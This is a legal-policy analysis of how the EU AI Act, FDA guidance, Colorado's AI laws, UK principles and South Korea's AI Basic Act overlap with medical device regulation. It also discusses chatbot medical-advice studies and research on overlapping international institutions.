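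The article refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art but otherwise sets no minimum for what Birch must receive. If Birch is a small company and Alder a large one, Birch may have to accept Alder's standard terms. A company that publishes a software tool under an open-source licence usually does not need a written agreement of this kind, but the exemption excludes general-purpose models. It is unclear how a developer could reach such an agreement with a device maker that downloads its model, unless the licence itself is enough.

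#### The opt-out

If Birch instead takes Alder's finished chatbot and sells it to hospitals for diagnosis, Birch becomes the provider under Article 25(1), because it has changed the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Alder is no longer the provider of that specific system, but Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate closely with Birch. Where relevant, Alder must supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give Birch targeted access for testing and validation.

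Alder can avoid all of this with one sentence in its terms of use clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that never wanted to serve hospitals, but it can also leave Birch fully responsible for a system whose workings it cannot examine.

The opt-out appears in Article 25(2), which deals with finished systems, not in Article 25(4), which also covers models. Alder therefore cannot use it to avoid an agreement when Birch builds directly on the model. Alder could instead prohibit medical use in the model's licence, but Birch could not then lawfully use the model for its tool. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify how far such terms protect a supplier.

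These duties begin in August 2028 for AI in medical devices. If Parliament and the Council move devices to Section B before then, Birch will lose its rights under Article 25 unless EU institutions write similar ones into device law.

A hospital could also change the purpose of Alder's general chatbot without buying anything from Birch, by telling its doctors to use it for diagnosis. Under Article 25(1), the hospital becomes the provider only if the change makes the system high-risk. Devices that hospitals make for their own patients do not automatically count as high-risk, so the high-risk duties might fall on neither the hospital nor Alder.

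### Which authority supervises the system?

Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that run on a general-purpose model if the system and the model come from the same company or corporate group. This covers Alder's general chatbot. If a national authority has good reason to suspect that the chatbot breaches the AI Act, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

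Article 75(1) makes an exception for systems related to products covered by Annex I laws. According to the recitals, national authorities should remain responsible in some cases, particularly where sectoral supervision exists. Under the AI Act, a national authority supervises Alder's health service if it is a medical device, and the AI Office does if it is only a wellness service. Alder's description of the service therefore affects both its duties and its supervisor, which creates some opportunity for forum shopping.

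For the hospital tool, national authorities supervise Birch and the hospital, while the AI Office supervises Alder's model. If a fault in the model causes the tool to give a wrong diagnosis, the national authority may be unable to find the cause in Birch's records. Under Article 75(3), it can ask the AI Office for information about the model and should receive, within 30 days, what the AI Office considers relevant. How well this works will depend on whether the information the AI Office collects, mainly to assess systemic risk, helps explain a particular medical error.

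A separate rule gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. The rule has no exception for medical devices. If Alder's service were a high-risk device built into such a search engine, the AI Office would supervise it under the AI Act while a national authority enforced the MDR.

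This could also bring back double reporting. Article 73(10) spares device makers from reporting harm to health under both laws. But for high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office, Article 75(1a) applies only paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73, which omits the exemption. If the text is read literally, the maker of such a device would have to report a death involving it under both laws. This may be a drafting oversight, since the European Union gives no reason for it.

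### Can "not medical advice" keep a chatbot outside device law?

In the EU, a disclaimer can keep a product outside the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) if it matches everything else the provider says about the product. In 2023, Hauglid and Mahler observed that providers of consumer chatbots often claimed their products were only for information or wellness. They noted that the provider of a weight-loss chatbot, for example, could easily word the chatbot's purpose to avoid the MDR. They also warned that the AI Act's risk classification was vulnerable to "speculative formulations" of a system's purpose.

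The CJEU's ruling in *Brain Products* (2012) gives providers some support. The court held that a system for recording brain activity did not need certification as a medical device if the manufacturer had not conceived it for medical use. A chatbot does not become a device simply because many people ask it for diagnoses. However, a provider's promotional materials also count as evidence of its intended purpose. If Alder's advertising showed a parent asking the chatbot whether a child's rash was meningitis, a small-print notice would not be convincing evidence of a non-medical purpose.

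Under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. A provider that presents its system as broadly useful must exclude such uses consistently across all its materials. Otherwise the guidelines treat those uses as intended, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. The draft also distinguishes intended use from foreseeable misuse, so it is not entirely clear how much weight a system's capabilities should have.

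Hauglid and Mahler expected a similar approach while the Act was still under negotiation. They thought providers of general-purpose systems would probably have to meet at least some high-risk requirements unless they expressly excluded all high-risk uses.

The stricter approach helps less with medical advice than with other uses. The European Commission's draft on Annex I products states that the AI Act does not extend sectoral laws to new products. A general chatbot that is not a device under the MDR therefore cannot be a high-risk device under the AI Act, however people use it. Annex III does not cover ordinary medical advice either. It covers emergency triage, but it is uncertain whether that includes a chatbot telling someone at home whether to call an ambulance. Alder may therefore need to clearly exclude sorting job applications in all its materials, while a much simpler notice may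 be enough for medical questions.

#### When the chatbot is a device after all

A declared medical purpose does not always lead to strict rules. Hauglid and Mahler argue that a chatbot that provides therapy may belong in class I, which does not require a notified body. In their view, Rule 11 is mainly about software that informs decisions or monitors the body. Rule 22 puts certain automated treatment devices in class III, but they read it as covering effects on biological functions, whereas cognitive therapy works through conversation. Official guidance from 2019 put some cognitive therapy software in class III, but they note that the 2021 guidance did not repeat the example.

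Their argument about Rule 11 is open to dispute. A chatbot that judges a patient's mood to choose the next exercise arguably provides information for a treatment decision, which would put it in class IIa or above. But if they are right, a chatbot that talks to suicidal patients could be exempt from Articles 9 to 15, even though an error could be fatal.

Their other example is an AI system that writes up medical consultations. A system that only transcribes may not be a device, while one that summarises the conversation or drafts the doctor's assessment probably is. Yet a transcript that leaves out an allergy could harm the patient just as a bad summary could. The authors think providers might play down how much their systems generate, to avoid both laws.

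### How the FDA treats chatbots

US federal law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A chatbot that advises patients therefore does not qualify, and its provider has to argue that it is not intended for medical use or that it is a low-risk wellness product.

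The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance documents on decision support and wellness products on 6 January 2026. Law firms disagree somewhat about what the change means for AI. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* describes the documents as covering technologies such as wearables and AI chatbots. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented them as promoting AI innovation. They also find it unusual that the FDA made such large changes without asking for public comment.

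According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will enforce device requirements less strictly for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. The agency also does not plan to focus on wellness products that measure values such as blood glucose. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes these changes as giving companies more flexibility in some areas, but not as a wholesale revision of FDA policy.

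A disclaimer is not enough under the new FDA guidance. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that even lower-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its labelling, claims or functions suggest clinical decision-making, time-critical use or a particular disease. Under the European Commission's draft, too, a product's functions can count against what its maker says. Read literally, the FDA guidance would cover nearly every chatbot on the market, because a general chatbot can discuss almost any disease. However, under another FDA rule, a company's knowledge that health professionals use its product for a different purpose is not enough by itself to prove that the company intends that use.

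The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, has considered generative AI twice. In November 2024 it discussed how to regulate generative AI devices throughout their life, including after sale. In November 2025 it discussed mental health, using the hypothetical case of a chatbot that treats adults with depression. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health by then. The committee's advice is not binding. The meetings concerned products with a declared medical purpose and did not settle what should happen when people use a general chatbot as a therapist.

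### Experiments on medical use of chatbots

Experiments suggest that instructions and disclaimers do not reliably predict what general-purpose models do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested GPT-4 and Llama 3. They gave the models the FDA's criteria for decision-support software that does not count as a medical device, told them to stay within those criteria, and asked for help in a range of medical situations. Both models stayed within the criteria when asked about preventive care, but in emergencies all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's resembled the output of a regulated device, for example by recommending a specific treatment for an urgent condition.

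The result is a problem for a provider that relies on instructions to keep a chatbot away from medical decisions. It does not show that the models were dangerous, because their advice was medically appropriate. It also does not make them medical devices in law, since that depends on intended use, and both models are long out of date. Refusing to answer would not necessarily be safer, because a bystander at an overdose may need to know at once what to do.

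Models have also become less likely to add warnings themselves. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and checked the answers for a statement that they were not professional advice. The share with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to 0.97% for the 2025 models. A provider's terms of use may still include a disclaimer, but users who don't read them will probably not see one.

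The most informative trial on the public's use of chatbots is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source.

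| | Relevant condition identified | Right level of care chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Some gave the model incomplete information, and others did not use its correct suggestions. The difference between 94.9% and less than 34.5% matters for the law because testing the model's capability alone would not have revealed it. Device law is better suited to finding such problems because it requires manufacturers to consider how the intended users will handle a product. However, the control group could use an ordinary search engine, which is not regulated as a medical device. The trial therefore does not show that chatbots leave people worse off than the tools they already have.

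In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's background, and collected 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service. It recognised typical emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of its responses to emergency cases it recommended care that was not urgent enough. That rate depends partly on which emergencies the researchers chose, and the study involved no real patients. Still, the service was giving advice that people may use to decide whether to go to hospital, even though its maker says it is unsuitable for diagnosis.

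All these experiments predate the models released in the second half of 2026, which may ask better questions and make fewer mistakes. No randomised trial of the public using those newer models for medical decisions appears to have been published. Higher scores on medical exams would not substitute for such a trial, because the models in the British trial already performed well when tested without users.

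## How do countries without a single AI law handle the same conflict?

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a national AI law like the EU's, and in both countries sectoral regulators were dealing with AI before anyone proposed a general law. Some American states have added general duties, but Colorado, the best-known case, exempts products that a federal agency already oversees. The UK government asks existing regulators to apply shared principles. South Korea has a general AI law, but a company can satisfy part of it by complying with a sector's own law. In all three countries, a regulator is responsible for the safety of medical devices, but it is much less certain that anyone has to check before sale whether a device treats people equally.

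### Colorado's first AI Act

The Colorado AI Act (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024) covered only one kind of harm, algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their age, colour, disability, ethnicity, limited English or another protected characteristic. This is almost the reverse of device law. Under the Act, a program that missed the same share of tumours in every group would have caused no harm, even if many patients died as a result.

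A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". This meant a decision with a significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident received something important, such as a job, a loan, housing or health care. The law's definition of discrimination covered only what was already unlawful, but it added a duty to look for discrimination in advance. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, document how they had tested for it, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if they found that their system had probably caused it. Most deployers had to assess each system every year. People could appeal against adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible.

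The Act had several exemptions for products and firms already under other supervision, with quite different conditions.

| Exempt system or firm | Condition for the exemption |
|---|---|
| A system that a federal agency, such as the FDA or the Federal Aviation Administration, has approved or cleared | The agency acted within its authority |
| A system that complies with a federal agency's standards | The standards are substantially equivalent to the Act or stricter |
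| A bank or credit union | Its supervisor applies equivalent or stricter rules on high-risk AI, which require audits for discrimination and measures to reduce it |
| An insurer | It is subject to Colorado's insurance law on algorithms, which prohibits unfair discrimination |
| A healthcare provider or insurer covered by the federal health privacy law, HIPAA | The AI only makes recommendations that a health professional must act on, and these are not high-risk |

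The bank exemption resembles the strict reading of the EU's equivalence test, because the sector's rules had to address the same harm as the general law. The insurance exemption also relied on a law about discrimination. But a medical device was exempt if the FDA had approved or cleared it, whether or not the agency had looked for discrimination.

National Law Review pointed to the FDA's deep experience with AI, including 882 AI devices authorised by May 2024. That experience is a good reason to trust the agency's judgement on whether a program finds tumours, but a weaker reason to assume that the agency has also examined whether patients have equal access to the program's benefits.

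### What FDA clearance leaves out

The FDA assesses whether a device is reasonably safe and effective. For most AI devices, however, the maker only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This process, called clearance, is less demanding than the premarket approval that the riskiest devices need.

If the maker of the skin-cancer app applied for clearance, a reviewer might well ask for results by skin tone, since a detection rate of 70% in darker skin is a problem of effectiveness. But if the earlier device had also been tested mainly on lighter skin, comparing the two could miss the problem. The reviewer would have less reason to object to the version of the app that detects cancer equally well across skin tones but rejects many photographs of dark skin. Under the 2024 Act, clearance would have excused the maker from looking for discrimination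 in either version.

The exemption also covered deployers. Suppose a clinic in Denver used the app's scores to decide which patients got its few dermatologist appointments. The FDA would have assessed how well the app detects cancer, but not how fairly the clinic allocates appointments. The clinic could still have argued that it was exempt because the FDA had cleared the app. The attorney general could have replied that the FDA had never cleared this use, and the clinic would have had to prove that the exemption applied.

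The exemption had a practical argument in its favor. If Colorado had required the maker to retrain the app, the change might have needed a new FDA review, and the maker would have been caught between two authorities. But this is an argument for coordinating remedies rather than for an exemption. The maker could have tested for unequal results and reported them to both authorities without changing the device.

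### The law that replaced it

The 2024 Act never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Colorado postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed that he would not enforce it while the state prepared its replacement. Elon Musk's xAI had challenged the Act in federal court, and Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill that repealed and replaced the Act (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time.

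The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers must instead tell people when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision. If the outcome is adverse, they must explain the technology's role within 30 days. The person can ask the deployer to correct incorrect data and to have a human review the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

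These rights help someone who has been refused a loan and suspects a mistake. They are less useful against discrimination, because a woman who receives an accurate explanation of her refusal still does not know whether the lender refuses equally qualified men less often.

The new law still exempts medical devices from these duties, and its exemption is wider. The 2024 Act exempted a system only if a federal agency had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it, while the new law exempts any device "subject to oversight" by the FDA. That seems to include the many low-risk devices that the agency regulates but does not review before sale. Holland & Knight (2026) describes the new law's accommodations for regulated sectors, including medical devices, as absent or underdeveloped in the old one, although the old exemption for devices was already generous.

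Colorado healthcare providers covered by HIPAA are also largely exempt, except when they make employment decisions. They must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and more information if an automated tool helps decide who receives financial assistance. The Denver clinic would therefore have to tell patients that it uses such technology, but not explain to a patient why the app had ranked her last.

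The medical device exemption leaves liability in place because it does not cover section 1707 of the new law, which confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under existing anti-discrimination law. The drafting is awkward because section 1707 uses terms defined in section 1701, from which medical devices are exempt. This should matter little in practice, since the law separately preserves people's existing rights and remedies.

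Section 1707 also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discrimination. A developer that cannot pass this liability to a hospital has some reason to test its product, even without a duty to do so. But a patient may never find out that other patients got better results, and so may never sue.

As of early December 2026, Colorado's new law is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's pending challenge could delay it. The attorney general's October draft rules kept the date, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber asked for at least another twelve months after the final rules. The attorney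 general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the hearing on those rules also complained of possible conflicts with existing laws. The legislature had anticipated some of these. A lender that already sends a notice under federal credit law does not need to send a second one if the first contains everything Colorado requires. If a healthcare provider's disclosures would conflict with federal health privacy law, the federal law prevails.

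### When does federal law displace state law?

Colorado chose to exempt medical devices, but states do not always have a choice. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also stop states from regulating a subject. Lawyers call both of these pre-emption.

The leading case on medical devices is *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). In 1996, a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's coronary artery. Riegel and his wife sued the catheter's maker, Medtronic, under New York law. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and federal device law bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones.

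The Supreme Court decided eight to one for Medtronic. It reasoned that premarket approval imposes federal requirements on the particular device, because the maker may not depart from the approved design without permission. A jury that found the design negligent would in effect impose a different requirement, so the Riegels' claims failed. State law may still provide compensation when a maker breaks the federal rules. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because she did not think Congress had meant to take away patients' right to sue when it passed a law to protect them.

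*Riegel* affects only some AI devices, because most reach the market through clearance. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that had also come through clearance, since a finding of substantial equivalence did not impose requirements on its design comparable to those in *Riegel*.

The pre-emption rule also mainly concerns safety and effectiveness. If Colorado required the skin-cancer app to detect 90% of cancers in every skin tone, and the app had premarket approval, the maker could argue convincingly that the state was adding an effectiveness requirement. A general law against discrimination by clinics would be much harder to challenge on this ground, because it isn't aimed at devices. So *Riegel* probably did not force Colorado to exempt every cleared device from its discrimination duty, and the exemption was mostly a political choice.

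### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

Since 2025, federal politicians have tried to displace state AI laws more broadly. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to look for ways to restrict them. The order cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a harmful law, on the theory that it could force AI models to produce false results.

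In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan presented a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes these as laws related to AI development. If Congress adopted that wording, the bill would be more likely to pre-empt a duty on developers to test for bias than a duty on clinics to explain their decisions, though courts would have to decide where development ends and use begins.

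The administration also kept using Colorado as its example. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though the state had already repealed it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal pre-emption move since December 2025. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). Its argument about the president is strong, since an executive order instructs the government and does not repeal a state's statute. Its argument about agencies is a little too broad, because an agency can displace state law if Congress has given it that power, but it is doubtful that any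 agency has such power over AI in general.

Congress does not appear to have passed a general pre-emption law by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterms, although the new Congress could agree on a federal standard.

Such a standard might change little for medical devices in Colorado, where they are already exempt. It would matter more for software the FDA doesn't oversee, such as a program that decides which patients qualify for a service. If Congress removed state duties without creating a federal one, perhaps nobody would have to check that program for bias before use.

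### An anti-discrimination duty inside health law

The United States has also tried writing a duty to protect rights directly into health law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI systems as well as paper flowcharts and formulas.

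The rule forbids hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations from discriminating through such tools. Since May 2025, it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring race or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

This approach fills part of the gap that FDA clearance leaves, because the Denver clinic must follow the rule even if the FDA has cleared the tool. It also puts the duty on the organisation that knows how it uses the tool. But the developer has no direct duty, and a small clinic may not be able to find out what a program's inputs measure.

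The duty to search also misses some important cases. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that selected patients for extra care. The program did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, and it underestimated Black patients' needs because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The study estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Since no input measured race, a hospital using such a program would arguably have no duty under the rule to identify it, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The same is true of the skin-cancer app, which receives photographs but no separate entry for skin colour.

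The provision on decision tools was still in force at the end of 2025. That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left this one in place. Its status at the end of 2026 is less certain. Its practical force is also doubtful, because in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice puts a group at a disadvantage. Biased medical software usually causes this kind of discrimination, since few developers set out to treat any group of patients worse.

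### The United Kingdom's shared principles

In 2023, the UK government chose to rely on existing regulators instead of creating a general AI law or a new AI regulator. It asked them to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. The principles are not legally binding, though the government expected to later require regulators to take them into account.

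Two laws can hardly conflict under this design, because the principles do not create a second set of duties. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies device law and interprets the principles for its own sector. But it can enforce fairness only as far as device law or another statute allows. Device law in Great Britain still derives largely from the EU directives that preceded the MDR, and it lets the makers of much medical software assess their own products.

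Within these limits, the MHRA opened the AI Airlock in 2024, a programme in which manufacturers test AI devices under its supervision, partly to find out where the current rules do not fit. In September 2025 it launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. The agency can adapt to what it learns from real products, but a trial programme for a few devices does not oblige every manufacturer to look for bias.

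An independent review of equity in medical devices, led by the public health professor Margaret Whitehead and published in March 2024, found that pulse oximeters can overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, so doctors may not notice how ill these patients are. The devices had been in common use for decades under safety law. Unequal accuracy can therefore persist even when it endangers health, which is the harm a device regulator is supposed to prevent.

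British equality law covers part of the remaining gap. The Equality Act 2010 forbids hospitals to discriminate against patients. It also requires public bodies, including the MHRA and NHS hospitals, to consider the need to eliminate discrimination in their work. A hospital buying the skin-cancer app should therefore consider how well it works on dark skin. But the Act does not specifically require the app's maker to test this before sale, and the hospital may lack the data to test it itself.

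### South Korea's deemed compliance

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields such as medical devices, hiring and loan assessment. Companies that provide these systems must manage the risks, explain the results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep documentation.

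Medical device makers therefore have duties under both the AI law and device law, as in Section A of the EU's AI Act. South Korea reduces the overlap through deemed compliance. If a company has already taken equivalent measures under another law, as a presidential decree prescribes, the authorities treat it as having taken the measures the AI Basic Act requires. Unlike Colorado's exemption, this requires a device maker to have taken comparable measures, and the regulator's approval alone is not supposed to be enough.

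The result depends on what counts as comparable, as it does under the EU's equivalence test. If the authorities accept a maker's risk file under device law simply because both laws call for risk management, the maker no longer has to check for effects on basic rights. It still has to add that check if the authorities also compare the harms each law covers.

The AI Basic Act also contains a separate assessment of effects on basic rights, but companies only have to make an effort to do it. Public bodies should give preference to products that have been assessed, which gives manufacturers that sell to public hospitals a commercial reason to do the assessment. Other legal protection against discrimination is weaker than in Britain or the United States, because South Korea has long lacked a comprehensive anti-discrimination law. There has been little enforcement of the Act so far, since the government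 promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Which harms does nobody have to prevent?

The table shows how each of the three designs handles three faults: the skin-cancer app misses more cancers in darker skin, the app rejects more photographs of darker skin but misses no cancers, and a hospital uses an accurate device to ration appointments unfairly.

| Design | Missed cancers | Rejected photographs | Unfair rationing |
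|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado: exempt devices that the FDA oversees | The maker, under FDA rules | Nobody clearly before sale | The hospital, under general anti-discrimination law |
| United Kingdom: existing regulators apply principles | The maker, under device law | Nobody clearly before sale | The hospital, under equality law |
| South Korea: equivalent measures count as compliance | The maker, under device law | The maker, unless its device file is accepted as equivalent | Unclear |

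All three designs make someone responsible for missed cancers, but the pulse oximeter shows that a legal duty does not guarantee that anyone finds the problem. The rejected photographs are the most likely to be overlooked, because a hospital may see only that some patients need to come in for an examination.

Unfair rationing is different because the maker may have done nothing wrong. Only the hospital can see how it combines the app's scores with its own waiting list, so a rule that excuses the hospital because the device is safe excuses the one organisation able to prevent the harm. Section 1557 avoids this mistake for hospitals that receive federal money.

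South Korea's design could protect people best, but only if officials apply a demanding test of equivalence. The British approach is more flexible, but it is hard to hold a regulator responsible for a harm that Parliament never clearly assigned to it. Colorado's medical exemption has the clearest gap. The state had already written a better clause for banks in the 2024 Act, which would have exempted them only if their supervisors required them to look for discrimination and reduce it. If legislators had applied the same condition to medical devices, FDA clearance would have excused a maker only from checks that the FDA had made.

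## What does research on overlapping institutions predict?

Colorado, South Korea and the EU had to decide how far one authority may rely on another's checks. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem for more than twenty years, because states often set up several institutions for the same subject without ranking them. Their work gives reasons to expect vague rules, companies that look for lenient assessors, and harms that no institution deals with. But most of this work concerns institutions with no common court or parliament, so only part of it is likely to hold inside the EU.

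### The regime complex for plant genetic resources

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no agreed hierarchy among them. Its example was control of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. For most of history, anyone could take and use these. By the late 1990s, states claimed control over wild plants on their territory, and companies could obtain patents or similar rights over varieties they had bred.

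The rules behind this change came from five sources: a 1961 convention on the rights of plant breeders, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), an international network of gene banks that store crop samples, the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, and TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Many governments took part in several of these but sent different people to each. Agriculture ministries dominated at the FAO, environment ministries in the biodiversity convention, and trade negotiators in TRIPS. The resulting rules often clashed. In 1983, for instance, FAO members declared all plant genetic resources a common heritage that should be available without restriction, although the 1961 convention already gave breeders rights over some of them.

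Raustiala and Victor expected such contradictions to arise mainly at the "joints" between institutions. They also expected states to settle most of them while implementing the rules, for two main reasons. Negotiators with very different interests can rarely agree on precise rules, so they choose broad wording that everyone can accept. Changing the wording later is difficult, because reopening one agreement tends to reopen others. TRIPS, for example, required states to protect plant varieties through patents or some other "effective" system, but left open what that system should look like. The negotiators planned a review that would draw on what states had tried, but it had barely begun by the end of 2003.

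In the case of the gene banks, states turned to new law only after easier solutions had failed. The banks gave samples to anyone, while the biodiversity convention let states control access to their plants. The gene bank network first tried to ignore the new rules or to separate samples collected before 1992 from later ones. Separating them proved expensive and almost unworkable, since a modern crop variety can descend from dozens of strains. After about a decade, states agreed on a new treaty that put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a shared pool. Companies that sell products based on the pool pay part of their profits into a common fund.

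### How actors exploit overlap and how institutions contain it

The best-known tactic is forum shopping, or choosing the venue most likely to give a favourable result. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, studied countries that could take a trade dispute either to the WTO or to a regional body. Busch argues that they consider the precedent a ruling would set as well as the case at hand. Some want a precedent that affects all their trading partners, some want one that affects only a few, and others want none. In the 1990s, the United States took its complaint about Canada's treatment of foreign magazines to the WTO, while Mexico took a dispute over American tariffs on brooms to a panel under the North American trade agreement.

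*The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2009) gives an example closer to product safety, from Judith Kelley's research on election monitoring. Governments chose the monitors they expected to be most favourable, then used differences between monitors' reports to justify suspect elections. The party under inspection chose the inspector, much as a manufacturer chooses its notified body. But Alter and Meunier warn that forum shopping is the most discussed effect of overlap, not necessarily the most common. One reason is that institutions can limit the choice of forum. *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (Davis, 2009) finds that WTO rules restricting coercion elsewhere steer the most difficult trade issues into the WTO.

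Regime shifting is more ambitious because it aims to change the rules themselves. In *Regime Shifting*, Helfer (2004) describes how developing countries that disliked TRIPS took intellectual property issues to four other regimes whose mandates suited them better. In public health, for example, they encouraged the World Health Organization to address the balance between patents and access to medicines, then cited its statements in WTO negotiations. According to Alter and Meunier, TRIPS requirements did not fundamentally change, but these countries secured more flexibility than American and European industry may have wanted.

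States can also create a contradiction on purpose, which Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency. Alter and Meunier define it as making a contradictory rule in a parallel institution to undermine an existing one. The biodiversity convention contains language that can be read as ranking patents below environmental protection and development. Its supporters hoped an obvious conflict with TRIPS would force a new negotiation.

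Overlap can also become more orderly over time. Gehring and Faude (2014), in *A theory of emerging order within institutional complexes*, argue that states belonging to two competing institutions want both to remain useful, so they tend to accept a division of labour. For instance, environmental agreements set the trade restrictions that protect endangered species, while the WTO mostly deals with restrictions that a state imposes on its own.

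In *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, Pratt (2018) examined more than 2,000 policy documents on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. Institutions that deferred to each other, by accepting each other's rules, were more likely to work on separate parts of a problem. Deference saved effort, but it also reflected differences in power, since organisations with weaker members tended to defer to those with stronger ones. An institution may therefore defer to another for reasons largely unrelated to which one protects people better.

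### Does overlap help or harm?

Critics say overlap favours those who are already powerful. Alter and Raustiala (2018) review this argument, made by Daniel Drezner and others, in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*. Rich states can send experts to every meeting and threaten to leave any institution that does not give them what they want. Overlap also blurs responsibility, because a government can point to its obligations under one institution to explain why it ignores another, and the institutions can blame each other when something goes wrong.

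The worst cases occur when an institution's solution to its own problem creates a problem for somebody else. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the example of hydrofluorocarbons. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 encouraged their use because they do not destroy the ozone layer, but they are potent greenhouse gases. States took almost thirty years to agree on an amendment to phase them down. The officials who protected the ozone layer were doing their job well. Similarly, a notified body can be excellent at finding missed cancers but never check whose photographs an app rejects.

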